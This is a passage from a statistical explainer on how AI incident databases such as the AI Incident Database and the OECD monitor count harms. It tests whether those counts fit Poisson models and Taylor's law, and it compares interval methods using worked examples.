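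| Process with a mean of one incident a year | D | Years in which the interval misses the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 1 | 1.9% |
| Yearly rate varies with Ω = 0.25 (gamma-distributed) | 1.25 | 3.3% |
| Clusters of exactly four | 4 | 22% |

A varying rate does little harm to the Poisson interval here, but clustering does more. If incidents come in clusters of four, an average of one incident a year means 0.25 clusters a year. At least one cluster then occurs in 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22%, of years, and the interval misses in all of those years.

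Larger clusters cause fewer but worse errors. If incidents come in groups of ten, a group occurs in only about 10% of years, but a count of 10 has a lower limit of 4.8, nearly five times the true rate. The other 90% of years have no incidents, so an analyst could have several years of data without any sign of clustering. When a sparse series has four incidents in a month, reading the reports to see whether they share a cause is probably more useful than estimating b.

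## What do published AI incident counts record?

Published totals of AI incidents are counts of database entries, and a single entry can cover anything from a minor collision to a fraud with thousands of victims. The two best-known sources, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, both group news stories about the same event into one entry. Human editors do this for the AI Incident Database, while the OECD relies mainly on software.

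### From news stories to entries

In the AI Incident Database, a report is a source document, usually a news article, which anyone can submit. An incident is the editors' record of an event, with its own ID number. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to attach later articles, lawsuits and official responses to the existing incident instead of creating a new one. The database had 6,173 reports in May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026). At about the same time, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents, or roughly one for every four reports.

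By mid-November 2026, the highest ID on the AI Incident Database home page was 1828. The number of incidents is somewhat lower, because editors retire an ID when they merge duplicate entries. Each incident adds one to the total, regardless of how many people it harmed. Incident 1824 was a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people, while incident 1825 involved a driverless bus in Japan that hit a stone wall and injured nobody.

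Several editing rules affect the count:

- **Cause.** Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system.
- **Near harm.** A dangerous robot counts if a worker has to cut its power, but usually not if it detects the fault and shuts itself down.
- **Campaigns.** Editors may create one incident for a whole campaign and others for events within it, so the same harm can enter the total twice.
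- **Date.** Editors use the date of the event if they can, then the date when harm first occurred. If they know neither, they use the date of a legal filing or first report, and the publication date only as a last resort.

Some harms have no natural count or date. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm came into use, or when the harm ended, since some families lost their children to foster care. One could reasonably count the scandal as a single incident or as one incident per family, and the choice would change the total by far more than any Poisson interval allows for.

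The OECD monitor receives groups of articles from a news service, and language models classify each group as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. Mengesha and colleagues identify two problems with its counts. The monitor processes news in a rolling four-day window, so an article published a week after the first one about the same event may become a second incident. The monitor also includes composite stories, which describe a pattern of harm instead of one event.

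In spring 2026, the OECD's monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so quoting the combined total as the number of incidents would have overstated it by 58%. One hazard entry is for an article about how people might use AI for espionage, disinformation and cyberattacks, with no actual harm reported. The latest combined total, from early October 2026, is about 18,100, according to the OECD.

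### Backlogs and revisions

Editors at the AI Incident Database number incidents in the order they add them but date them by when they happened, so counts for past years can keep rising. For example, a Taiwanese scam began in 2022, prosecutors announced charges in September 2026, and its entry was among the database's newest in November. If editors date the scam by its start, it will raise the count for 2022.

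For the same reason, the number of new IDs is a poor measure of how many incidents are happening. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that editors added 148 IDs between May and July 2026. An earlier roundup by Atherton reported 108 between November 2025 and January 2026. The increase could come from more harm, more press coverage or faster editing.

The delay also depends on the kind of incident. Abraham and colleagues found a mean delay of 170 days between a self-driving incident and its report. For deepfakes since 2021, the mean delay was 17 days and the median was one day. The latest months of a self-driving series are therefore probably much less complete than those of a deepfake series.

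The choice of date can reverse a trend. Abraham and colleagues found a falling trend in self-driving incidents when they counted by report date. When they counted by the date of the event, their regression showed the expected count growing by 44% about every 37 months.

### From harm to database entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a harm must pass through before it adds to a count:

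1. Detection: the harm occurs and someone is able to notice it.
2. Attribution: someone recognises that an AI system was responsible.
3. Recording: someone makes a record of the harm, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the event fits the database's definition.

A fatal driverless-car crash is likely to pass every stage, because it is sudden and dramatic and a regulator will investigate it. The contrasting example is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. The victims may never learn why they were rejected. If they do, they may not have the money to sue, and the story may go unreported. The lender could eventually replace the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

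A harm's chance of being recorded is the product of its chances of passing each stage, so small changes compound. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of harms pass each of the six stages. Then 0.7^6, or about 12%, reach the database. If 80% pass each stage, about 26% reach it, so the count more than doubles with no change in the number of harms.

The expected count is therefore a product of three quantities:

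expected count = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × chance of being recorded.

Suppose people hold 4 million conversations with a chatbot, 30 per million cause harm, and the database records 10% of those harms. The expected count is 4 × 30 × 0.1 = 12. It would double to 24 if the number of conversations doubled, if each conversation became twice as likely to cause harm, or if journalists covered twice as many cases. Neither the count alone nor an interval calculated from it shows which of these changes occurred.

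A low chance of being recorded does not in itself make a count less Poisson. Suppose the true number of harms has mean μ and dispersion ratio D, and each harm independently has the same chance r of being recorded. The recorded count has mean rμ, and its variance is the sum of two parts: r(1 − r)μ from chance in the recording and r²Dμ from variation in the number of harms. Dividing by the mean gives

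recorded D = 1 − r + rD = 1 + r(D − 1).

If D is 1 for the harms, it is also 1 for the recorded entries, but if D is 4 and the database records 10% of harms, D for the entries is only 1.3. A badly overdispersed series of harms can therefore produce a nearly Poisson series of entries. The Poisson interval may then be about right for the rate of entries, but that would not show that the harms are close to Poisson.

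### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried several ways to measure how often AI chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, self-harm or suicidal thoughts in conversations with US users who had sought support. They used a language model to find matching entries in both databases, and checked the entries themselves.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
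| Harms that those entries describe | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | over 5,000 times |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | about 10 times |
| Individual cases left in the OECD monitor after removing duplicates and composites | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |

The two AI Incident Database entries from 2024 each describe one person's suicide. Of the 12 from 2025, six describe individual cases, three report safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful answers, and three are composite stories. Two of the composites account for almost all of the harm count. One is based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm.

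In a Poisson comparison of the two years, the strength of the evidence for a rise depends heavily on which entries are counted. If the rate had not changed, each of the 14 entries would be equally likely to fall in either year, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would have a probability of 1.3%. Counting only the individual cases gives a split of 6 to 2, and the probability of a split at least that uneven is 29%. For the 3 to 1 split in the cleaned OECD data, the probability is 63%.

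Both databases record far fewer incidents than the estimated number of harmful conversations. Mengesha and colleagues based that estimate on OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this figure to all major chatbots, whose weekly US users they put at 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. This gave 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then multiplied these totals by the share of undesired responses, which they assumed was 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

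Harmful conversations therefore rose from 2.4 million to 4 million while exposure tripled, so harm per conversation fell from 0.60 to 0.33. This estimate suggests that chatbots became safer per conversation, even though all the raw counts point towards growing danger. After allowing for rough errors in their estimates, Mengesha and colleagues put the probability that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell at 58.6%.

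That modest confidence seems right. The assumed share of undesired responses was 60% from January 2024 through July 2025, so the whole improvement comes from the last five months of 2025. It depends on OpenAI's own assessment of its newer models and on the assumption that other companies' chatbots improved equally. That assumption matters more because ChatGPT's share of users was falling at the time.

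### A comparison with mandatory reports

Driverless cars are a rare case where a news-based count can be checked against a more complete one, the collision reports that California requires. Companies must report each collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues collected 793 of these collision reports. The highest monthly count was 22, compared with four in the news-based database.

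Besides the weak correlation between the two series, they tested whether both led to the same conclusions about risk. They sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", according to the size of the count and its recent trend. They did this separately for the database and the mandatory reports, for January 2019 to February 2025. (They give the length of this period as 85 months, although it contains 74.) The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa rescales agreement so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect:

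kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

The sparseness of the database explains part of this poor result. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, which put those months in a phase called "no evidenced occurrence". The mandatory reports never fell into that phase, so the two sources could not agree in those months. Even with perfect agreement in all the other months, kappa would have been only about 0.40. Sparseness isn't the only problem, though, because the phases matched in just a third of the months when the database had incidents.

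The mandatory reports cover collisions in California, while the database's self-driving series also includes incidents from other places and some that were not collisions, such as allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driving software.

Mandatory reports and the AI Incident Database can differ widely, as they did after Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023, when one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian. In the mandatory reports, Cruise's collisions dropped to nearly zero, from six to eight a month. In the database, the average for self-driving incidents was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a burst of media coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, but an analyst using only the database would have seen no sign that Cruise's collisions had fallen.

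### Do these counts meet the Poisson conditions?

For a count to be Poisson, incidents must occur independently and one at a time, at a rate that does not vary randomly. Interpreting the count as a rate of harm also requires knowing the exposure and assuming that the chance of an incident being recorded stays the same.

AI incidents are probably not independent, because many AI products share the same underlying models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, states that over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers. A defect in one provider's model could therefore harm customers of many companies in the same week. As with a scam campaign, these harms would appear as a cluster in the count only if editors created a separate incident for each company.

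*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether repeated failures of one model are one incident or many. The AI Incident Database has a category for such failures called variants, which are distinct incidents that involve the same system as a known incident and have similar causes and harms. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) introduced the category in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* because they expected generative AI to make the number of incidents rise sharply. If editors file repeated failures as variants and an analyst counts only the original incident, the count will rise more slowly than the harm.

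The OECD monitor is more likely to break the condition that incidents arrive one at a time, because it can split one event into several entries. As an illustration, suppose that half of all events produce one entry and the other half produce five. The cluster formula, D = E[K²]/E[K], gives

D = (½ × 1 + ½ × 25) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 5) = 13/3 ≈ 4.3,

even if the events themselves are Poisson. A 95% Poisson interval would then cover the long-run mean only about 65% of the time.

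Deepfake incidents provide the clearest evidence against a constant rate. Abraham and colleagues studied 296 of them from March 2017 to September 2025. They adjusted the monthly counts for Google searches for "deepfake" and for the popularity of deepfake software on GitHub. An algorithm that detects lasting shifts then found one in March 2022. The unadjusted average was 0.2 to 0.3 incidents a month before the shift and 6.5 after it.

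The exact date of the main break is uncertain. Changing how quickly older software lost weight in the adjustment moved it to February 2022 or September 2021, and the raw counts did not surge until 2023. But every version had a large and lasting rise. Even if the counts were Poisson around one average before March 2022 and around another afterwards, D across all 103 months would be about 4.4. The overall average of 2.9 incidents a month would also describe both periods poorly.

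The recording of incidents also varies over time. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had supplied 84% of all submissions to the AI Incident Database. If a few of the busiest contributors stopped submitting, the count could fall without any change in AI. The database's editors accept or reject reports under what its website calls a "growing rule set". In October 2026, a new edition of the guide clarified when campaigns and the events within them can be separate incidents.

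Press and public attention may also affect how many incidents are recorded. In the deepfake data, a rise of one standard deviation in Google searches was associated with 88% more incidents, after controlling for software and the time trend, though this could be chance (p = 0.12). If attention changes the probability that an incident is recorded from month to month, it causes overdispersion just as a varying underlying rate does.

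Exposure is unknown for most AI systems because companies seldom publish how much people use them. Rates are difficult to estimate even for driverless cars. Abraham and colleagues divided 39 incidents in the AI Incident Database by the 23.4 million miles driven in California between December 2020 and November 2024, which gives 1.67 per million miles. The exact Poisson interval for 39 incidents runs from 27.7 to 53.3, or 1.2 to 2.3 per million miles. However, as they acknowledge, the incidents come from several jurisdictions while the miles are only from California. The interval accounts for chance in the count but not for this mismatch. If half of the incidents had happened elsewhere, the Californian rate would be about 0.8 per million miles, well below the interval.

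### Will mandatory reporting produce better counts?

Laws that require companies to report incidents could reduce the dependence on journalists. The EU, California and New York have passed such laws for AI, and Mengesha and colleagues found no others as of May 2026. Their rules differ in who must report and what counts:

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
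| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents, including death, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of fundamental rights | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI models | Critical safety incidents, such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
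| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, as California defines them | Set separately by the Act |

Article 55 of the EU AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The wider Article 73 duties will take longer to produce data because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", *The National Law Review*, July 2026).

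These laws are unlikely to lead to detailed public counts soon. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's reports go to different authorities, none of which has to combine or publish them, and that the two state laws do not require public disclosure of incidents. Any totals the authorities did publish would not be comparable with existing counts. For example, the EU's definition of a serious incident excludes near misses, while the AI Incident Database includes them.

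The state laws would also produce very small counts, because they apply to only a handful of developers and mostly to extreme events. A year with no critical safety incidents would be unsurprising. One such year would be compatible with any long-run average from 0 to 3.69 incidents a year, which is the exact Poisson interval for a count of zero.

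## Do AI incident counts follow Taylor's law?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of Taylor's law on AI incident counts. A small test is possible with the public AI Incident Database. The usual fit to its yearly counts by category gives an exponent of about 2.4. Growth alone can give Poisson counts a similar exponent, so this fit does not establish that the counts follow Taylor's law with strong overdispersion. There are too few yearly counts to show whether any overdispersion remains after allowing for growth.

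### How growth imitates the law

As in the earlier example of a rising monthly count, a trend inflates the variance of Poisson counts when an analyst pools several years:

pooled variance = average mean + variance of the changing means.

Suppose that the expected count grows by a factor g from one year to the next and averages m over the two years. It is 2m/(1 + g) in the first year and 2gm/(1 + g) in the second. The variance of two numbers is half their squared difference, so

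pooled variance = m + 2 × ((g − 1)/(g + 1))² × m².

This has the same form as mean + Ω × mean², the variance of a count whose underlying rate varies randomly. If every category grows by the same factor, the categories all lie on one curve, and its slope on logarithmic axes approaches 2 as the mean rises. But the rates here are not random, and each yearly count has a D of 1.

For example, a late-2025 copy of the AI Incident Database has 149 incidents for 2023 and 215 for 2024, so g is 1.44. The coefficient of m² is then 2 × (66/364)², or about 0.066. The table uses this coefficient for invented Poisson categories that all grew by a factor of g.

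| Average count per year | Variance from Poisson variation | Variance from growth | Apparent D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 50 | 164 | 4.3 |
| 500 | 500 | 16,400 | 34 |

The apparent D passes 2 at an average of only 15 incidents a year. If the largest categories also grow the fastest, the slope can exceed 2.

### Three yearly totals

The same copy of the database has 98 incidents for 2022, so the three yearly totals are 98, 149 and 215. Their mean is 154, and their variance is (56² + 5² + 61²)/2 = 3,441. Dividing the variance by the mean gives a D of about 22, at which a 95% Poisson interval would cover the true value only about a third of the time.

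Nearly all of that variance is growth. The constant-growth curve that best fits three Poisson counts rises by 48% a year, with expected values of 99.25, 146.50 and 216.25. Booth (2026), writing in *TIME*, similarly put the rise in reported incidents at 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. A chi-squared statistic measures how far the counts are from the curve, by dividing each squared difference by the expected value and adding up the results:

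(98 − 99.25)²/99.25 + (149 − 146.50)²/146.50 + (215 − 216.25)²/216.25 ≈ 0.07.

If the counts were Poisson around the curve, this statistic would average 1, because there are three counts and the curve has two adjustable parameters. The fit is almost exact. Poisson counts with these expected values would have a pooled D of about 23.5, slightly higher than that of the real totals.

The close fit doesn't show that the yearly totals are Poisson, because a two-parameter curve will often pass close to three points. Poisson counts would fit this well about 20% of the time, and counts with a D of 4 about 10% of the time. A test at the 5% level would detect a D of 4 in only a third of cases.

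The totals also depend on who counted the incidents and when. For 2024, The National's *When AI goes wrong* (2025) gave 265 incidents, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gave 233, and the copy from late 2025 has 215. All three totals are for the same year in the same database, but the highest and lowest differ by 50, which is more than three times the Poisson standard deviation of about 15 at a count of 215. The differences may come from the choice of date and from later revisions, which Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) also warns about.

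For this reason, an analyst should not add a year from one snapshot to a series from another. Growth rates within a snapshot are safer to compare. Stanford HAI has 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from its own figure of 233 for 2024. That is compatible with growth of 48%, which would split the two-year total of 595 into 240 and 355. However, late reports will probably add more incidents to 2025 than to 2024.

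### Seven categories

A Taylor plot needs several counts with different means. The late-2025 copy sorts incidents into the seven risk domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the database's entries. With two years of data, each domain gives one point, and the variance for that point is half the squared difference between the domain's two yearly counts.

| Category | 2023 | 2024 | Mean | Variance |
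|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 19 | 26 | 22.5 | 24.5 |
| Privacy and security | 14 | 12 | 13 | 2 |
| Misinformation | 31 | 40 | 35.5 | 40.5 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 39 | 83 | 61 | 968 |
| Human–computer interaction | 7 | 10 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| AI system safety and failures | 34 | 40 | 37 | 18 |

The fitted slope, b, is the sum of the products of the deviations in log mean and log variance, divided by the sum of the squared deviations in log mean. This gives 12.32/5.09, or about 2.4. Without the misuse category, the slope is 6.50/3.50, or about 1.9. Both values are well above the Poisson exponent of 1.

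Neither value is reliable. The logarithm of a variance calculated from two Poisson counts has a standard deviation of about 2.2. Dividing by √5.09 gives a standard error of about 1 for the slope, so an exponent of 2.4 is only 1.4 standard errors above 1. If editors had dated just one of the 14 privacy incidents to 2024 instead of 2023, both counts would have been 13, and the category would have dropped off the plot because a variance of zero has no logarithm. Gamma regression avoids taking the logarithm of each variance, but it still relies on only two years of data.

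Growth also accounts for part of the slope. If we put the seven means into the growth formula (with its coefficient of 0.066) and fit a line to the resulting variances, the slope is about 1.5. Noise in the variance estimates would raise the fitted slope further, because it lowers the average log variance, and does so most for the smallest categories here.

A better test is whether the counts vary more than Poisson counts would if all categories grew at the same rate. Of the 364 incidents, 149 (40.9%) happened in 2023, so with equal growth each category should have about 40.9% of its incidents in that year.

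| Category | Expected in 2023 | Expected in 2024 | Contribution to chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 18.4 | 26.6 | 0.03 |
| Privacy and security | 10.6 | 15.4 | 1.79 |
| Misinformation | 29.1 | 41.9 | 0.22 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 49.9 | 72.1 | 4.06 |
| Human–computer interaction | 7.0 | 10.0 | 0.00 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 3.7 | 5.3 | 0.80 |
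| AI system safety and failures | 30.3 | 43.7 | 0.77 |

The contributions add up to about 7.7, with 6 degrees of freedom. Poisson counts with common growth would reach that total 26% of the time, and the threshold for rejection at the 5% level is 12.6. The test therefore does not reject a Poisson model with common growth, even though the same counts gave an exponent of 2.4.

But the test would often miss real overdispersion:

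| True D in every category | Chance that the test rejects Poisson counts |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 21% |
| 2 | 39% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 4 | 79% |

Dividing the statistic by its degrees of freedom gives an estimated D of 1.3, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 6.2. A 95% Poisson interval would have over 99% coverage if D were 0.5, but only 57% if D were 6.2. The data are therefore consistent both with a Poisson interval that is too wide and with one that is far too narrow.

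More than half of the statistic comes from misuse, which doubled while the other six categories together grew from 110 to 132 (20%). A common growth rate fits those six very well, with a statistic of 1.5 on 5 degrees of freedom. Comparing misuse with the rest gives p = 0.01, but misuse was chosen for this comparison after looking at all seven categories. Multiplying by seven to allow for that raises the p-value to about 0.09.

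Other evidence suggests that the categories grow at different rates. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation has risen every year since 2022, while the share it attributes to a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that some gain share, while others lose it or come and go. A sound test should therefore give each category its own trend, but with only two years of data, those trends would fit exactly and leave nothing to test.

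### Too few replicates

Some exponents near 2 come from too few replicates, which are separate runs of the same process. In *Sample and population exponents of generalized Taylor's law*, Giometto, Formentin and colleagues (2014) studied random multiplicative growth, which can push b above 2. They distinguished the population exponent, which follows from the true mean and variance, from the sample exponent, which researchers fit to the means and variances of a limited number of replicates.

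With R replicates and t steps, the sample exponent is close to the population exponent only when t is much smaller than log R but still large enough for the long-run formula to work. When t is much larger than log R, the sample exponent approaches 2, whatever the population exponent is.

To see why, suppose that after many steps the luckiest replicate has size X, far larger than all the others combined. The sample mean is then about X/R and the average squared size is about X²/R, so the variance is roughly R times the squared mean, which gives a slope of 2. The true mean and variance depend on even luckier histories, which are so rare that the sample probably contains none.

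Take the earlier example of an AI product whose number of users either rises by 40% or falls by 20% each month, with equal probability. Its population exponent is 2.75. Squaring gives extra weight to growth, so the average squared size depends mainly on histories in which the number of users rises in 1.4²/(1.4² + 0.8²), or about 75%, of months. For large t, the probability of such a history is roughly e^(−It), where

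I = ln 2 + 0.754 × ln 0.754 + 0.246 × ln 0.246 ≈ 0.135.

The number of products that an analyst needs is roughly the inverse of that probability, e^(0.135t):

- about 26 products for two years of monthly data
- about 3,300 for five years
- about 11 million for ten years

Giometto and colleagues confirmed the two regimes in simulations. With a million replicates and 10 steps, the sample exponents matched the population exponents, which varied with how often the growth factor switched. With 10,000 replicates and 400 steps, the sample exponents were all close to 2.

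The theory also agreed with field data. In counts of Dutch ground beetles over eight years, the average exponent did not differ significantly from 2. Exponents for the New York forest that Cohen and colleagues studied were also compatible with 2. These data support the theory less strongly than the simulations do because, as Giometto and colleagues point out, other population models also predict an exponent of 2.

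An exponent near 2 across a few dozen similar AI products could result from the small sample, so it would not show how the variance of their incident counts grows with the mean.

### Sudden shifts

A growth curve removes a trend properly only if the trend is smooth, but AI incident counts have also jumped. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* found a lasting rise in deepfake incidents around 2022. *Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2026) reports a larger shift in 3,494 records from the OECD's monitor. It counts 1,288 incidents in the 107 months before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 (12.0 a month) and 2,206 in the 23 months after (95.9 a month).

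Suppose the monthly counts were Poisson with a mean of 12.0 before the release and 95.9 after it. Over all 130 months, the mean would be 26.9. The variance would be about 1,059, of which 1,032 would come from the shift in the mean, so D would appear to be 39. If every category shifted by the same factor, the extra variance would again be proportional to the squared mean, and the exponent would approach 2.

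The size of this shift is doubtful. The paper describes it as a 4.6-fold increase, but 95.9/12.0 is 8. Its yearly figures also conflict with its total, because 892 incidents in 2023 and 198 in January to October 2024 would leave 1,116 of the later incidents for December 2022 alone. The change in vocabulary is more convincing, because terms such as "hallucination" and "jailbreak" became common only after the release. This change suggests that the monitor began to record a new kind of incident, although greater press attention probably raised the count too.

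OECD counts have since become much larger. According to Stanford HAI, they peaked at 435 in January 2026, when the six-month average was 326. Steady growth would have to be about 13% a month, or more than fourfold a year, to produce that gap. A burst in January is more plausible, but one peak is not enough to estimate D.

### Five months of dated incidents

Monthly counts from the AI Incident Database allow a more detailed test, though over a very short period. Atherton's roundups list every new incident with its date. The roundups for August to October 2025 and November 2025 to January 2026 contain 209 incidents, 114 of which happened between August and December 2025. January's count of 13 is almost certainly incomplete, so the table omits it.

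| Month in 2025 | Incidents listed | Expected with constant growth | Contribution to chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 26 | 19.3 | 2.29 |
| September | 10 | 20.9 | 5.71 |
| October | 29 | 22.7 | 1.78 |
| November | 18 | 24.5 | 1.74 |
| December | 31 | 26.5 | 0.75 |

If the trend is not removed, D is 75.7/22.8, or 3.3. The best-fitting growth curve rises by 8% a month and leaves a chi-squared statistic of 12.3 on 3 degrees of freedom. Poisson counts would produce a value that high only about 0.7% of the time. The estimated D after removing the trend is 12.3/3, or 4.1.

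Comparing neighbouring months gives a similar result without assuming any particular curve. A slow trend changes little from one month to the next, so half the average squared difference between neighbours mostly measures random variation. Here that is (16² + 19² + 11² + 13²)/8 = 113, about five times the mean.

These monthly counts are the best evidence so far that the database's incident counts remain overdispersed after removing growth. However, a D estimated from five months is extremely uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 1.3 to 57. The result also depends on September, because the other four months are compatible with a single Poisson mean (p = 0.29). Two scams are dated 1 October, which could be a placeholder for an unknown day. Moving them into September would raise the p-value for all five months from 0.007 to 0.025.

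The September count could be low for reasons other than a real fall in harm. Atherton explains that editors sometimes have to choose between adding another deepfake advert as its own incident and waiting until there are enough to form a cluster. A change in how they make that choice, or in any other stage of reporting, would affect the monthly counts.

Some incidents on the lists were clearly not independent. Fake images of home intruders caused emergency calls in Ireland and the Netherlands in early October, and two newspapers sued the AI company Perplexity within two days in December. But a few such pairs would raise D only slightly. If a tenth of all events produced two entries and the rest produced one, the cluster formula would give a D of (0.9 + 0.4)/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 1.2.

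Counting incidents by when editors added them gives a smoother series. Quarterly additions from August 2025 to July 2026, inferred from ID numbers, were 101, 108, 109 and 148. These are compatible with Poisson counts and constant growth (p = 0.30). But editors can process only a limited number of submissions, which could smooth the series even if harm came in bursts.

None of this provides a Taylor exponent, because estimating one requires counts with a wide range of means. The five months of data give an estimate of D for only one series, whose expected count barely changed.

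### What would a sound test look like?

A convincing test would need to separate random variation from growth, changes in the database and chance. An analyst could proceed as follows:

1. Download a full copy of the database and keep it. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page offers a download but warns users not to treat the database as a "static data product". Results from a dated copy are reproducible even if editors later revise the entries.
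2. Fix one definition of an incident, one rule for dates and one version of the categories. The MIT AI Risk Repository uses a language model to classify incidents and has improved it over time, so the analyst should apply the same version to every year.
3. Leave out the most recent months. In the two lists above, 98 of the 208 incidents with dates happened before the three-month period in which editors added them.
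4. Choose many categories with a wide range of means, and use the same window length for all of them.
5. Fit a separate trend to each category, with a step wherever there is independent evidence of a lasting shift. Estimate the variance from what remains.
6. Simulate several thousand sets of Poisson counts with the fitted trends as their means. Repeat every step of the analysis on each set, including the trend fitting, and compare the real exponent with the simulated ones.

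The last step matters most because it shows which exponent the procedure tends to give for growing Poisson counts. If that exponent is 1.8, an exponent of 1.9 in the real data would be unremarkable. The simulated counts are as sparse as the real ones, so they also reproduce the artefacts of sparse categories. The analyst should run the same comparison for D.

A stiff curve fitted to remove the trend leaves some of it in the variance, while a very flexible one also removes random variation. With only one history, an analyst cannot tell a trend from a random change that lasts for years. The test can therefore measure short-term variation, but not how much the rate might have drifted if history had gone differently. The analyst should choose the type of curve before seeing the exponents and report the results for several alternatives.

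The AI Incident Database is probably still too small to test the exponent. A test might use 36 months of data, with no trend, from the seven categories above at their 2024 rates, which range from 0.3 to 6.9 incidents a month. If Ω were 0.1 in every category, the expected slope would be only about 1.15, because most of the counts would be too sparse for the varying rate to matter. The standard error would be about 0.12, so the exponent would usually be indistinguishable from 1.

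Overdispersion is easier to detect than the exponent. In the same example, the misuse category has a D of 1 + 0.1 × 6.9, or about 1.7. A chi-squared test of its 36 monthly counts would detect this overdispersion about 73% of the time. An analyst could therefore learn that a Poisson interval is too narrow for the largest category long before learning whether Taylor's law describes all seven categories.

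An analyst could measure the exponent well with 20 categories whose means are spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 100 incidents a month. With 36 months of data and Ω still at 0.1, the expected slope would be about 1.5 and its standard error about 0.05. But those categories would total about 460 incidents a month. The AI Incident Database had about 30 a month in 2025. The OECD's monitor came closer, with a recent average of 326, but an analyst would first have to merge its duplicate entries.

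## Which interval should be reported instead?

For a long-run mean rate, the best general replacement for the Poisson interval is one that estimates the dispersion ratio D from the data and allows for the error in that estimate. Several methods do this, and one invented series is enough to compare them. Suppose a chatbot causes these numbers of incidents in twelve successive months:

0, 2, 1, 0, 6, 1, 0, 1, 3, 0, 2, 8

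The 12 monthly counts total 24, so their mean is 2. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 72, so the variance is 72/11 ≈ 6.5 and D is about 3.3. We assume that exposure was the same every month and that the expected count had no trend.

| Method | 95% interval for the long-run monthly mean |
|---|---|
| Exact Poisson | 1.3 to 3.0 |
| Quasi-Poisson, with D from monthly counts | 0.9 to 4.5 |
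| Negative binomial | 1.0 to 4.1 |
| Quasi-Tweedie | 0.9 to 4.5 |
| Bootstrap of single months | about 0.8 to 3.5 |
| Bootstrap of three-month blocks | 1.2 to 2.8 |
| Quasi-Poisson, with D from three-month totals | 0.9 to 4.6 |

### Scaling by the dispersion ratio

The quasi-Poisson method keeps the Poisson estimate of the mean but assumes that the variance is D × mean. The total c then has a standard deviation of √(Dc). Dividing by c gives the relative error, which is approximately the standard error of the logarithm of the rate:

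standard error = √(D/c) = √(3.27/24) ≈ 0.369.

The interval runs from the estimated rate divided by e^(t × standard error) to the estimated rate multiplied by the same factor, where t is the 97.5% quantile of Student's t distribution with 11 degrees of freedom (one less than the number of months). Here t is 2.20 and the factor is e^0.813, or about 2.25. The estimated rate is 2, so the limits are 2/2.25 ≈ 0.9 and 2 × 2.25 ≈ 4.5.

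Calculating the interval on the log scale keeps its lower limit above zero and makes it extend further above the estimate than below, which suits skewed counts. The t quantile replaces the usual 1.96 because D is estimated from the data, with little precision. A rough 95% interval for D runs from 1.6 to 9.4, and leaving out December would reduce the estimate of D from 3.3 to 2.25.

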